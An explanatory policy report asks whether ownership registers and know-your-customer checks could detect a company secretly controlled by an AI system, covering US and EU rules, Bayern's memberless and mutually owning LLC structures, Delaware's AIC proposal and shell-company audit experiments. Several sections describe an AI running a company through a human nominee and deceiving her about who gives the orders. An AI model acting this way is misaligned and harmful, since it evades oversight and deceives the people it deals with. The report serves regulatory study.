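# Could ownership registers and know-your-customer checks detect a company controlled by an AI system?

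## What ownership registers and know-your-customer checks look for

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts, open bank accounts and hold shares in other companies. The documents that create it don't have to show who makes its decisions, which makes companies useful to people with something to hide. The World Bank found anonymously owned companies in 70 per cent of grand corruption cases, according to *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026), a brief from the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU.

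Governments have two main ways to identify the people behind a company. Ownership registers are official databases in which companies declare who owns and controls them. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are how a bank or other regulated firm establishes who its customer is and who owns or controls it. An AI system that decided what a company did would be a new sort of hidden controller, and nobody designed either system to detect one. Whether they could do so anyway depends on what information they collect and how it is used.

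### Legal owners and beneficial owners

Suppose Anna owns all of company A, and company A owns all of company B. The legal owner of B is company A, because the shares are in its name. The beneficial owner of B is Anna, the natural person (the legal term for a human being) who ultimately owns or controls it. She would still be the beneficial owner if she put five more companies between herself and B.

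Most national definitions of a beneficial owner are based on the one from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The FATF Recommendations define a beneficial owner as the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a customer, or on whose behalf someone conducts a transaction. The definition explicitly includes anyone who exercises ultimate effective control over a company.

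Ownership is the easier half to apply because it is measured by a number. The FATF gives 25 per cent as its example of a controlling stake, and most countries have adopted that figure. When ownership runs through a chain of companies, the usual method is to multiply the stakes. If Anna holds 60 per cent of company A, and A holds half of company B, she has 30 per cent of B and counts as a beneficial owner. Ben, who holds the other 40 per cent of A, does not count because he has only 20 per cent of B. A company owned equally by five partners would have no beneficial owner on this test.

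The other half of the definition, control by other means, covers such cases. A person with no shares may still control a company through the right to appoint most of the board, a private agreement with the shareholders, or a relative who follows their instructions. They may also use a nominee, a real person who holds shares or a directorship on another's instructions. This is the half that matters for AI, since a system that ran a company would have little need to own any of it. It is also much harder to check than ownership, because an understanding between two people may leave no documents, unlike a shareholding.

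National rules define "control" differently. American banks follow a rule set out in *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026), an order from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau in charge of anti-money-laundering rules. The bank must obtain the name of each individual who directly or indirectly owns 25 per cent or more of the equity, and of one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct the company, such as an executive officer or senior manager. The bank therefore collects at most five names, and the one given for control may be the chief executive's, even if the chief executive takes orders from someone else. The American register used a broader test. According to Holland & Knight's *What Happened To FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act?*, companies had to disclose any individual who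 exercised substantial control.

### What a register gets, and what a bank gets

An ownership register records what a company declares about itself. In most countries that have one, the company or its agent uses the national definition of ownership to work out who its owners are, and enters them in an online form. *Predictions and facts* describes this process; it is published by Open Ownership, a non-profit that helps governments build these registers. The company files this information when it registers and again when the facts change.

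Who checks the form varies by country. Slovakia and the United Kingdom use third parties to help with verification, and the United Kingdom now also requires directors and declared owners to prove their identity. Open Ownership distinguishes between verifying that a named individual is who they claim to be and verifying that this individual is the beneficial owner. A passport can prove identity, but no standard document proves beneficial ownership, so a register that checks only identities can list real people who are not the beneficial owners.

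Banks, by contrast, have their own legal duties towards their customers, called customer due diligence. In countries that follow the FATF standard, these duties also bind corporate service providers, which form companies for clients and often supply addresses and directors.

Like the register, the process starts with what the customer says about itself. Under the American rule, the company gives each beneficial owner's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number (or a permitted substitute for foreigners), and the person providing these details certifies that they are accurate. The bank then verifies the identity of the people named "to the extent reasonable and practicable", and may finish within a reasonable time after the account opens. The bank may take the customer's word that these people own the company unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on that claim.

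The bank then learns what the account is for and works out what activity to expect from such a customer, including roughly how much money will move, from whom and to where. It watches the account for activity that doesn't fit and, if it suspects crime, files a suspicious activity report with the authorities. A register has no equivalent process and relies on someone questioning the declaration. The bank can compare the declaration with the payments, perhaps over years, which gives it some chance of noticing a mismatch.

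Ownership registers and know-your-customer checks are less independent of each other than they look. European banks can consult the registers as part of their checks, and the same person often fills in the forms for both, so a false name in one may appear to be confirmed by the other. EU law therefore forbids banks to rely on the register alone and requires them to report discrepancies.

### The United States after the rollback

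The United States was late to adopt ownership registers and has since mostly abandoned them. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to create a federal register that law enforcement, intelligence and security agencies could search, but not the public. Holland & Knight notes that until then, privately held companies did not have to identify their real owners, so banks had to do it.

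The reporting rule took effect on 1 January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Courts issued nationwide injunctions against it within the year. In March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing the Act against American citizens and domestic companies, then issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. That left about 20,000 foreign companies subject to the rule.

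FinCEN's final rule, effective on 14 August 2026, makes the exemption permanent. Foreign companies that register to do business in an American state must still report, but only their non-American owners, so a foreign company owned entirely by Americans has no owner to report. FinCEN announced on 11 August that it would also delete the reports US persons had already filed. CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law* puts their number at about 15 million. The bureau plans a single deletion, covering American data received before 11 February 2027.

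The Treasury argues that the requirement made law-abiding small businesses spend time and money, and that "indiscriminate collection" would not give investigators highly valuable information. Mary Moriarty and Laura Conover, the chief prosecutors of Hennepin County in Minnesota and Pima County in Arizona, sued in November 2026. They argue that nobody can know in advance which companies will deserve scrutiny, so the records are useful only if the government collects them beforehand. Without them, an investigator must subpoena one bank after another and often gets thin or inaccurate answers. The prosecutors' reasoning seems right, but there is little evidence of how well the register would have performed, because it ran for less than fifteen months before the exemption and faced litigation for the last part of that time.

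Twenty states and the District of Columbia had already sued on 27 October. National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* reports that they allege FinCEN had no authority to exempt more than 99.9 per cent of the companies Congress meant to cover, and that they want the court to stop the deletion. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says it is unclear whether the deletion has begun. The exemption remains in force for now despite the suit.

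The end of reporting may also not be "permanent". The Act is still law, and according to Mondaq, a future administration could bring reporting back with a new rule. A federal appeals court upheld the Act in December 2025. *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* (Pinner, 2026) reports that on 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to it. However, a new rule would not bring back the deleted files.

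That leaves the banks. The August rule did not touch their duty to ask corporate customers about beneficial owners, and Bisanz and colleagues note that FinCEN reaffirmed its importance. But FinCEN had already loosened that duty six months earlier. Since 2018 a bank had been obliged to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners each time the company opened an account. Under the order of 13 February 2026 it need do so only in these cases:

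- when the company first opens an account with that bank;
- when the bank knows facts that would reasonably call the earlier information into question;
- when the bank's own risk-based procedures call for it.

In the last case the bank can reuse the old information if the customer confirms, even verbally, that it is still correct.

The order changes less than it might seem to. Guidance from 2018 already let a bank skip the new form if the customer confirmed the old one, and banks had complained for years about certifying the same owners several times in a day. FinCEN judged the change unlikely to undermine the system. Banks may keep the old practice, and they must still monitor accounts. But if control of a company changes hands after it opens its first account, the bank no longer has to ask about ownership when the company opens another. It will ask only if it notices something or has a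 procedure that happens to apply. This makes a difference for a controller who arrives late and keeps the original owners' names on file.

FinCEN acknowledges that the law requires it to revise the banks' rule now that the register has shrunk. A separate April 2026 proposal on banks' anti-money-laundering programmes would still require ongoing customer due diligence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*.

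### The European Union: one rulebook, fewer readers

Europe has kept its registers. The argument there is about who may read them.

A 2015 EU directive required every member state to set up an ownership register, open to the authorities and to firms with due diligence duties, such as banks, notaries and lawyers. Anyone else had to show a "legitimate interest", which the directive did not define. A 2018 amendment dropped that condition and opened the registers to the public. In November 2022 the Court of Justice struck down the amendment, ruling that unrestricted access violated the rights to privacy and data protection. At least eight countries promptly suspended public access, including for journalists, according to Transparency International EU. Fourteen formally kept it, but often charged fees, required identity checks or let users download only one record at a time.

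On 21 May 2026, in a case about Italian trust mandates, the Court upheld public access to beneficial ownership data for people with a legitimate interest (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Anti-money laundering*, 2026). The latest ruling, *Jautiva*, came on 3 September and concerns legal owners. Seventeen minority shareholders had objected to a Latvian law that put details of every shareholder of a public limited company online, including identity numbers and email addresses, for any unidentified user to download in bulk. The Court held that EU law does not require such disclosure and that data protection law forbids it where access has no conditions (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24*, 2026).

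*Jautiva* also bears on the difference between owning a company and controlling it. The Court declined to treat shareholders in general as taking part in running a company, because directors are appointed to their functions and exercise powers that shareholders do not have merely by holding shares. Mondaq's *Jautiva* says in a heading that shareholding does not in itself amount to control.

The rules on who can see ownership registers are still changing. Italy narrowed private access in December 2025 to people with a "relevant and differentiated legal interest", according to A&O Shearman's *Operation of the register of beneficial owners*. A further case from Luxembourg concerns when owners may have their own entries hidden, according to MLex's *Limits on access to beneficial ownership data face EU top court review* (2026).

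Outsiders lose access to the registers, though police and banks keep it. In 2018 the Czech branch of Transparency International used Slovakia's public register to show that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company. Transparency International campaigns for open registers and picks its best examples, but this one shows that outsiders can identify an owner without a bank or ministry acting first.

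From 10 July 2027, Regulation 2024/1624 will replace differing national rules on customer due diligence with a single text that binds banks and other firms directly. It sets a common ownership threshold of 25 per cent, as FEBIS, a federation of business information firms, also reports on its page *Beneficial ownership*. The regulation counts control by other means separately and allows lower thresholds for riskier kinds of company.

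Both jurisdictions now rely more on regulated firms. FinCEN described the question at account opening as an important control when it abandoned the domestic register. According to Mondaq's *CJEU Judgment In The Jautiva Case*, the Court of Justice explained that Latvia did not need to publish everything partly by noting that authorities and regulated firms already have to identify, verify and monitor customers. The two jurisdictions still differ in that Europe has kept its data, while the United States plans to delete most of its own.

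### A human being at the end of every chain

The systems all assume, usually without argument, that every chain of ownership or control ends in a human being. Their definition of a beneficial owner requires a natural person. Open Ownership observes that most national laws therefore exclude computer programs as beneficial owners, and recommends keeping it that way, with verified humans behind every company. It knew of no case in which an AI had owned and controlled a company without human involvement, but thought an AI might come to hold effective control of a legitimate company.

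Requiring companies to name a human makes sense as a rule about responsibility, because a court can fine or imprison a person. But it limits detection, because the form asks for a date of birth and cannot truthfully record an AI system that controls a company. Such a company would instead name a shareholder, a director, or the senior manager whom many rules accept when no owner can be identified. That person and their shareholding might both be genuine. The bank could verify the passport and the register could publish the name without either checking whether that person made the company's decisions.

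## What it means for an AI system to control a company

Judging whether the person named on a form really controls the company requires a definition of control that still works when the controller might be a computer program. Company law is of little help because it gives powers to directors and shareholders and assumes that they use them.

### Whose decision stands

A workable test of who controls a company is to take something it does, such as signing a lease, and identify who decided on it. If someone else could have reversed that decision, and would probably have noticed and reversed it if they disagreed, they control the company. Otherwise, the original decision-maker does. Only those who could intervene without legal action count, because courts and regulators can reverse some decisions of every company.

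Suppose an AI system sets prices, orders stock and answers customers for an online shop. The owner reads a weekly summary and changes what she dislikes. The system makes thousands of decisions for each one of hers, but she controls the shop because its decisions stand only if she lets them. This is an AI-operated company. Now suppose she stops reading the summaries and approves whatever the system sends her. She keeps the same legal powers but no longer uses them. The shop has become an AI-controlled company, meaning that an AI system decides in practice what the company does, and the owner did not have to file anything to report the change.

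Share certificates, articles of association and bank mandates are good evidence of who has the power to reverse a decision, but poor evidence of whether that person would use it. The paperwork looks the same whether a director who approved 500 out of 500 proposals agreed with every one or read none of them.

Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, is a public example of an AI-operated business. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that an AI agent named Luna decides on stock, prices and daily operations and hires the staff. The people behind the shop opened it in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a retail business an AI can manage on its own, so they are presumably watching it and could end it.

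In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki uses a stricter test, under which an algorithm controls a company only if it makes the company's decisions without human participation and its human creator can no longer modify it. The second condition would exclude most AI systems that businesses use today, because the developer hosting a model can change it or switch it off. But a developer with millions of customers won't reverse a decision it doesn't know about. The looser test seems better for thinking about detection, since a company can operate without any human paying attention to it long before humans lose the power to intervene.

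### Four ways to mix AI and companies

Andres Knobel, writing in 2025 for the Tax Justice Network, a group that campaigns against tax abuse and financial secrecy, set out four situations that people tend to run together:

- A human uses AI to forge an identity, registers a company under it and controls the company.
- A human has an AI automate the registration of companies, down to their names and countries, and controls them.
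- A person or a company registers a new company and lets only an AI control it.
- An AI registers a company and controls it with no human involved.

Knobel sees little new in cases where a human stays in control. A forged identity serves the same purpose as a nominee, and the important question is whether the registry or the bank notices that the nominee doesn't exist. Mass registration resembles the old trade in shelf companies, which someone forms in advance and sells later. He thinks governments should regulate mass registration the same way.

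Cases in which the AI decides are harder. In Knobel's example of an AI acting alone, someone asks an open-source model to make money. The model decides to do so by setting up companies, and that person may own no part of them. A country with online registration could allow only persons to register companies. Knobel suggests that registries would then need something like the puzzles websites use to screen out bots, but he thinks AI may learn to solve those too.

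Knobel also separates AI control from ordinary automation. If someone writes a program that buys gold below one price and sells it above another, that person still decides what the company does, much as the creator of a trust decides how it works by giving instructions. For AI control, Knobel uses the lawyer Lothar Determann's definition of AI as a system that acts with "substantial autonomy", in ways its developers cannot always predict, explain or control. On this view, a founder with no technical background who only pays for an AI's services has no real influence over the company and can't reasonably count as its beneficial owner on grounds of control.

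This gives unpredictability too much weight. Owners often can't predict or explain what a talented human manager will do, but they still control the company because they can sack the manager. The founder in Knobel's example doesn't have to understand the AI to cancel the subscription. Whether the founder controls the company depends on whether cancelling would stop the AI and whether the founder would ever cancel.

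### Companies with no owners, and companies that own each other

A company that only an AI controls still needs a legal form, and most forms assume that somebody owns them. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already offers a way round this. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are its "members" and whose internal rules sit in a contract known as the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the steps:

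1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as an autonomous system determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the equipment and intellectual property on which the system depends.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The remaining company has no owner and is bound by agreement to do what the software decides. It can hold property, sign contracts and sue, but it must still obey the law, and a state could apply to dissolve it. If someone sued it, it would need a lawyer or risk losing by default. Bayern thinks a retainer arranged at the start could solve this. The software can be simple, and his examples include an algorithmic escrow agent.

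Matthew Scherer, Bayern's most persistent critic, raises the main objection, which is that courts wouldn't let an LLC continue after its founder and only member withdraws. He argues that even if the wording of the statutes allows this, it would defeat their intent and structure, and judges would treat it like any other technical abuse. LoPucki also calls Bayern's reading questionable, citing Scherer's argument that an LLC without members can exist only briefly under New York law and under the uniform act drafted as a model for the states.

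Bayern defends his reading but adds that the arrangement doesn't depend on it. The founder could instead form two LLCs, give both an operating agreement that defers to the software, make each a member of the other, and then withdraw from both. Each company would then have exactly one member, so a rule against memberless companies wouldn't apply. Corporation law would deny votes to shares held in such a loop, but the typical LLC statute has no equivalent rule, and the scheme doesn't require anyone to vote. LoPucki accepts that this version works and calls the pair a "dyad".

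Another of Bayern's variants keeps human members, but the operating agreement gives the decisions to the software, and the procedure for changing that is so demanding that in practice the members could never do it. Bayern calls these obstacles "vetogates", a term from political science for the points at which opponents can block a law. A register would correctly list these members as owners, even though they could not reverse the software's decisions.

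Bayern also makes three broader replies to the critics. He notes that lawyers once regarded the one-person company as a loophole, and it is now commonplace. He argues that courts would struggle to distinguish his structures from the many deadlocked or rigid companies they already tolerate. He adds that one permissive state would be enough, because other states generally apply the law of the place where a company was formed to its internal affairs. The last point is persuasive. But the claim that courts would accept a company with no members is a prediction about judges, and Scherer's opposite prediction seems about as plausible.

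The dispute over legal form matters less for detection, though, than it might appear. A company with no members has nobody to enter as an owner, and tracing the owners of two companies that own each other leads in a circle, so both structures look odd to an examiner who has ownership data. Knobel points out that circular ownership has been easy to set up for years and rarely means that nobody is in charge. In his example, a man called John arranges for two companies to own each other but still runs their bank accounts and signs their contracts, so the examiner looks for John. If an AI had taken John's place, someone would still have to sign. Under the American rule for banks, either of Bayern's structures would have to name an individual with managerial responsibility before it could open an account.

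LoPucki argues that an ownerless company controlled by an AI system could hire human agents and employees to open its bank accounts, meet its customers and appear for it in court, so that from outside it might be "virtually indistinguishable" from a company that humans control. But a system that can hire people to do this has little need for an ownerless company, because it could work through an ordinary one with a shareholder and a director. Bayern acknowledges in a footnote that an algorithm can direct some of an existing company's activities, to the extent that a contract can.

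LoPucki also claims, more broadly, that governments, particularly in the United States, can't determine who controls the companies they charter and so can't tell which have non-human controllers. His chief worry is that such companies would be most successful at crime. He adds that companies can move easily between jurisdictions, and that governments that earn fees from forming companies compete by asking them for less information. When he wrote in 2018, most American states didn't ask a new company who owned it, and a bill to require disclosure had been stuck in Congress for nine years. The Corporate Transparency Act now exempts domestic companies, so his description is largely accurate again, apart from the information banks collect.

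European governments hold the data that LoPucki found missing, so his claim needs a different argument there. He would have to show that a register can list the correct name without revealing who makes the company's decisions.

### Forms that would declare the AI

An AI-run company can operate openly, and some lawyers want to create a legal form for it. The most advanced proposal comes from Delaware, the legal home of nearly 2.3 million businesses. The state's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, announced it in July with John Nay, the head of the legal technology company Norm Ai. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, argue that autonomous commerce is already possible and will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court, unless the United States gives it an accountable way to operate there.

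The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. An AIC would have a single owner, called a member, and an AI agent as its manager. Its name must include "artificial intelligence company" or "AIC", and the public certificate that creates it must state that an AI agent manages it. The manager must document every action in a signed record. AICs could exist only inside a supervised 30-month trial, with each test limited to 24 months. Before dealing with another business, an AIC must disclose who its member is, that the test is temporary and where to complain. It may have any lawful purpose except banking. The bill's principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC could do anything a company can do.

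On paper this would be an AI-operated company, because the member can dissolve it at will and change the AI's structure and training, and every applicant must swear that it can terminate the agent. But the member might never step in, since the draft defines an AI agent as software that acts "without routine human supervision or intervention". The member isn't personally liable for the AIC's debts so long as the company has enough capital. It has some reason to keep watching, though, because it becomes liable if it uses the AIC to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, or if it allows business that it knew or should have known fell outside the AIC's stated purpose.

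The draft requires much less disclosure about people than about software. An individual could in principle own an AIC, but only entities may apply to join the trial, so every member during the trial would be a company or similar entity. The certificate names that member and need not identify any human owner. The AIC's registered agent, the firm that receives its legal papers, keeps the member's human representative on file. The trial's committee also gets the name of an individual contact, but the draft exempts the committee's files from the state's freedom of information law. Since Delaware companies no longer report their owners to the federal government, the public could know that an AI managed a company without knowing which human was behind it.

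The bill is not yet law and may never be. Quinn reported on 19 November 2026 that nobody had introduced it, and Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's briefing dated 30 November, says it is waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027. It will need three-fifths of each house to pass. In October, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), James Comer, the chair of the House Oversight Committee, demanded the state's documents on the plan. He was concerned that it could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless harm. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports related concerns from two legal academics. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia sees no overarching plan for dealing with the fallout, and David Hoffman of the University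 of Pennsylvania had worried about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the state is trying to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone from it.

The legal form would do little to help regulators find hidden controllers, because an AI system whose company had something to conceal would presumably not apply. Regulators would get detailed logs from companies that volunteered, passed a committee's review and put "AIC" in their names.

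In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib address this problem more directly and argue that voluntary adoption would not be enough. They worry that because AI systems copy themselves, split and merge, it may be unclear which one caused a harm. They distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties each of an AI's actions to a human principal, which they compare to what KYC rules do for payments. "Thick" identity picks out the AI agents themselves as lasting units with stable goals, so that the law can penalize the right one.

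The proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that identifiable humans own and AIs run. Each A-corp has a unique digital certificate, which the owner gives to an AI manager. The manager can pass limited permissions to other AIs. A contract or payment counts as the A-corp's only if it is made with the certificate. This supplies thin identity, because every valid act can be traced to the owners. Thick identity is supposed to emerge by itself. AIs need resources to pursue their goals, and the A-corp holds the resources, so the AIs in charge of one have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. That is an economic prediction about systems that mostly don't exist yet, and it could easily be wrong.

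The certificate would improve on a register entry because it would be tied to what the company does as well as to who owns it. But an A-corp's owner could be as passive as any other shareholder. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have averted, which implies that owners sometimes couldn't have averted it. Someone who knew the owner's name would know whom to ask about a decision, but not necessarily who made it.

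### Ana's company

Suppose Ana, who has a genuine passport, owns all the shares in a small trading company and is its only director. For a fixed monthly fee, she signs documents, makes payments and hires staff as an AI system tells her to. No human controls the AI. Who is the company's beneficial owner?

Under the FATF definition, the beneficial owner is Ana, because she is a natural person and owns the whole company. The definition also includes natural persons who exercise ultimate effective control, but here an AI system exercises that control, so no one else qualifies.

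If a man called Carl, rather than the AI, sent Ana the same instructions for the same fee, he would be a beneficial owner because he is a natural person with ultimate effective control. A register entry that named only Ana would then be false. The same entry is correct when the AI instructs her, even though her conduct is identical.

Ana is the company's real owner, because there is no other person for whom she could be holding the shares. As LoPucki notes, the law treats an algorithm as property, which can neither own things nor legally bind a human to carry out its decisions. If Ana stopped obeying the AI tomorrow and paid herself the company's savings, its creditors and the tax authorities might object, but the AI would have no claim against her. The answer would change if a human had set up the system and had an understanding with Ana about the profits, since she might then be acting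 on that person's behalf.

Many countries also have a fallback rule, taken from the FATF standard, that a bank records a senior manager when it can find no one who owns or otherwise controls the company. The fallback doesn't apply to Ana's company while she holds the shares. But suppose the company belongs to one of Bayern's pairs of LLCs and Ana is only its hired director. The bank finds no human owner and can't enter the AI as a controller, so it records Ana. If the record makes clear that she is listed as a manager, it shows that the search for an owner failed, but that would also be true of many ordinary companies with scattered shareholders.

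Ana also meets the control test in the American rule for banks, because she holds a senior position. She would still meet it if Carl were giving the orders.

A test of who benefits gives a less clear answer. As sole shareholder, Ana has the right to any dividend, but in practice she receives only her fee.

| Rule | Carl instructs Ana | An AI system instructs Ana |
|---|---|---|
| FATF definition | Carl, through effective control | Ana, as owner |
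| Senior-manager fallback | Ana, if she owns no shares and the bank fails to find Carl | Ana, if she owns no shares and the bank finds no other human |
| US control limb | Ana | Ana |
| Who benefits | Carl, if the profits reach him | Ana by legal right; by actual payments, nobody beyond a wage |

Ana's entry in the register would give her name, her date of birth and a 100 per cent shareholding. Better verification wouldn't help, because every item would be true. If Carl were giving the orders, an investigator could show that the entry was wrong by finding a payment to him or a message from him. An investigator who found the AI's messages would learn that it runs the company, but Ana's entry would still be correct.

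The example so far assumes that Ana always obeys the AI, and whether the AI controls the company depends on whether she does. If she reads each instruction, knows she can refuse and sometimes does, the AI is closer to an adviser whose advice she usually takes, and the company is AI-operated but not AI-controlled. A mixed case is more likely. She might refuse to pay a bribe but never question a price, a supplier or a new line of business. The AI would then control what the company does within limits set by Ana's conscience. Those limits might be wide, since few business decisions look wrong to someone who carries them out one at a time.

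It also matters whether Ana knows that her instructor is an AI. If she knows, she can answer truthfully when a banker asks how the company makes its decisions, although the standard forms don't include that question. If she believes that she works for a reclusive businessman, she will think she is fronting for a hidden owner and lying when she declares herself the beneficial owner, even though the declaration is true. An honest Ana might refuse to sign, or tell the bank about her supposed employer. The bank would then have good reason to investigate, but it would be looking for a man who doesn't exist.

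A person who unknowingly takes orders from an AI system may follow them for years because she believes they come from a businessman, then stop on the day she learns that he doesn't exist. She could have reversed the AI's decisions all along, and would have if she had known. The AI does control the company, but only for as long as it deceives her.

### Adding benefit to the definition

Knobel proposes widening the definition of a beneficial owner to include anyone who benefits from the company, especially financially. The Tax Justice Network had argued for this long before AI was a consideration. Colombia's definition already covers benefits such as the right to receive dividends. Knobel reasons that as long as humans still use AI for their own benefit, they will want the money, so following it should lead to at least one human whom a court can hold liable. He accepts that a passport would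 no longer be enough, and that registers might need to collect information on a company's assets, bank accounts, dividends and other payments.

A benefit test would work well for finding one sort of hidden human. Suppose that Marek set up Ana's AI, owns no shares and holds no office, but receives most of the company's profit as "consulting fees". He may escape a test of ownership, and also a test of control if he never gives an order and couldn't say what the company sells. He could still be identified by a benefit test, provided that somebody collects the payment data and recognises that the fees are a way of paying him the profit.

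Now suppose there is no Marek and the company earns €600,000 a year. It pays Ana €36,000 and two freelancers €30,000 each, spends €300,000 on stock, rent and computing, and keeps the remaining €204,000 to expand. No human gets more than a wage. If benefit means the right to dividends, as in Colombia, the test identifies Ana, who is already on the register. If it means money actually received, the result depends on the threshold. Knobel's wording covers any human who benefits "in some way", which, read literally, includes Ana, the freelancers, the landlord and the shareholders of the computing supplier. A threshold high enough to exclude ordinary wages and purchases identifies nobody.

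Knobel could fairly reply that his proposal was for a world in which humans use the AI, which is the more likely one for now. But the human who launches such a company may not want money from it. LoPucki's list of possible motives includes philanthropy, terrorism and a wish to have one's wealth serve some purpose indefinitely after death. In those cases, any benefit to the founder doesn't show up as a payment.

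The wider definition could still be worth adopting for liability. Ana would have to answer for the company as its owner, even if she had never taken a dividend, and a court could find her. Finding her would not identify whoever made the company's decisions.

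## How often hidden human controllers pass the checks, and how they are found

There seems to be no published test in which an AI-controlled company applied for registration or a bank account. The closest evidence is about people who hide behind companies. Much of it comes from a small group of political scientists who posed as such people and counted how many firms would help them.

### Shopping for an untraceable company

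In 2011 and 2012, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 corporate service providers in 182 countries for their Global Shell Games project. They wrote as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted a company to reduce their taxes, limit their liability and keep their affairs confidential, all of which a customer may lawfully request. To test the providers, the emails also asked which identity documents they needed. A provider that forms a company without establishing who the customer is breaks international rules, and the police may later be unable to trace that customer.

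The consultants presented different risks. The baseline consultant came from one of eight wealthy countries with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Another came from West Africa or Central Asia and worked in government procurement, a field known for bribery. A third was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism and worked for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia. In other versions, the consultant cited the rules, mentioned legal penalties or offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The researchers randomly assigned these emails to providers. Sharman, in the blog post *Global Shell Games*, compares this to a drug trial, because random assignment means that a difference in the replies must come from the email and not from the type of provider.

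Of the replies, 48 per cent did not ask for certified identity documents, and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents at all. The other 52 per cent includes providers who refused the business as well as those who asked for certified documents. The breakdown in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) implies that about a quarter of replies asked for certified documents and slightly more than a quarter turned the customer away.

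Most emails got no answer, and 8.4 per cent of all emails sent led to an offer of a company with no identity check. The researchers express this as a worldwide "Dodgy Shopping Count" of 12, the average number of providers a customer would have to approach to get such an offer.

The count was above 25 in offshore financial centres, 12 in developing countries and about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. American providers rarely answered, but 41.5 per cent of those that did asked for no identity documents, compared with 16.5 per cent elsewhere. Only 10 of the 1,722 in the American sample asked for notarised documents. The offshore centres probably did better because rich countries had spent years threatening them with blacklists, while nobody regulated company sellers in the United States.

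A country's laws are a poor guide to how its providers behave. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared providers' behaviour with the FATF's ratings of their countries' laws. The rating for beneficial ownership explained less than 4 per cent of the variation, and the ratings for customer due diligence explained almost none. In Findley and colleagues' 2022 paper, a broader index of financial regulation still explained only 17 per cent.

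### What changed the replies

Zimmerman, in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, breaks the results down by type of email. These are percentages of the emails sent to providers outside the United States:

| Email | No identity document | Uncertified document | Certified document | Refusal | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline client | 8.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 44.9 |
| Corruption risk | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 53.6 |
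| Terrorism risk | 5.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 58.1 |
| Cites the FATF's rules | 9.0 | 16.4 | 16.9 | 9.2 | 48.6 |
| Mentions legal penalties | 7.6 | 19.3 | 15.9 | 7.6 | 49.6 |
| Offers a premium | 6.0 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 49.9 |

Providers were less likely to answer a client who seemed to pose a bribery risk, but no less likely to offer him a company without an identity check. They made fewer such offers when the client seemed to pose a terrorism risk, mainly because more of them did not reply. Among those that replied, about 37 per cent asked the supposed terrorist financier for certified documents, compared with 34 per cent for the baseline client. The rules require firms to check riskier customers more closely, but these firms tended either not to reply to them or to treat them much like anyone else.

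Telling providers about the international standards made little difference to their behaviour, even though about 70 per cent of firms in a later survey, described by Allred and colleagues, had not known of them. The exception was in the United States, where some emails falsely claimed that the tax authority enforced the identity rule. That claim cut offers without identity checks from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent, apparently because providers cared about an enforcer they had heard of.

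The effect of offering a premium is harder to interpret. Fewer providers demanded certified documents from a client who would pay extra, which Findley and colleagues present as worrying. But fewer also offered a company with no documents (23 out of 381). This second drop is small enough to be chance, and either way the experiment gives no sign that extra money buys complete anonymity.

### Ten years later, and the banks

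The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. Governments had tightened their rules in the meantime, and many had set up ownership registers. In percentages of emails sent, with a slightly different count for the first round than the one above, the results were:

| Outcome | First round | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Offer with no identity document | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| Offer with an uncertified document | 10.2 | 9.1 |
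| Offer with a certified document | 9.7 | 5.6 |
| Refusal | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| No reply | 60.5 | 61.9 |

A customer trying to get a company without an identity check now had to approach an average of 10 providers instead of 11. Findley and colleagues put little weight on the difference, because they had compiled the second list of providers more thoroughly and some firms had left the industry. They conclude only that the checks had not obviously improved. That seems fair, although the fall in demands for certified documents is large enough to suggest that the checks had got worse.

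They also note that the ownership register, the main reform of the decade, did not require proof. Britain's register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". The experiment predates Britain's decision to verify the identities of directors and declared owners, which should at least prevent such entries.

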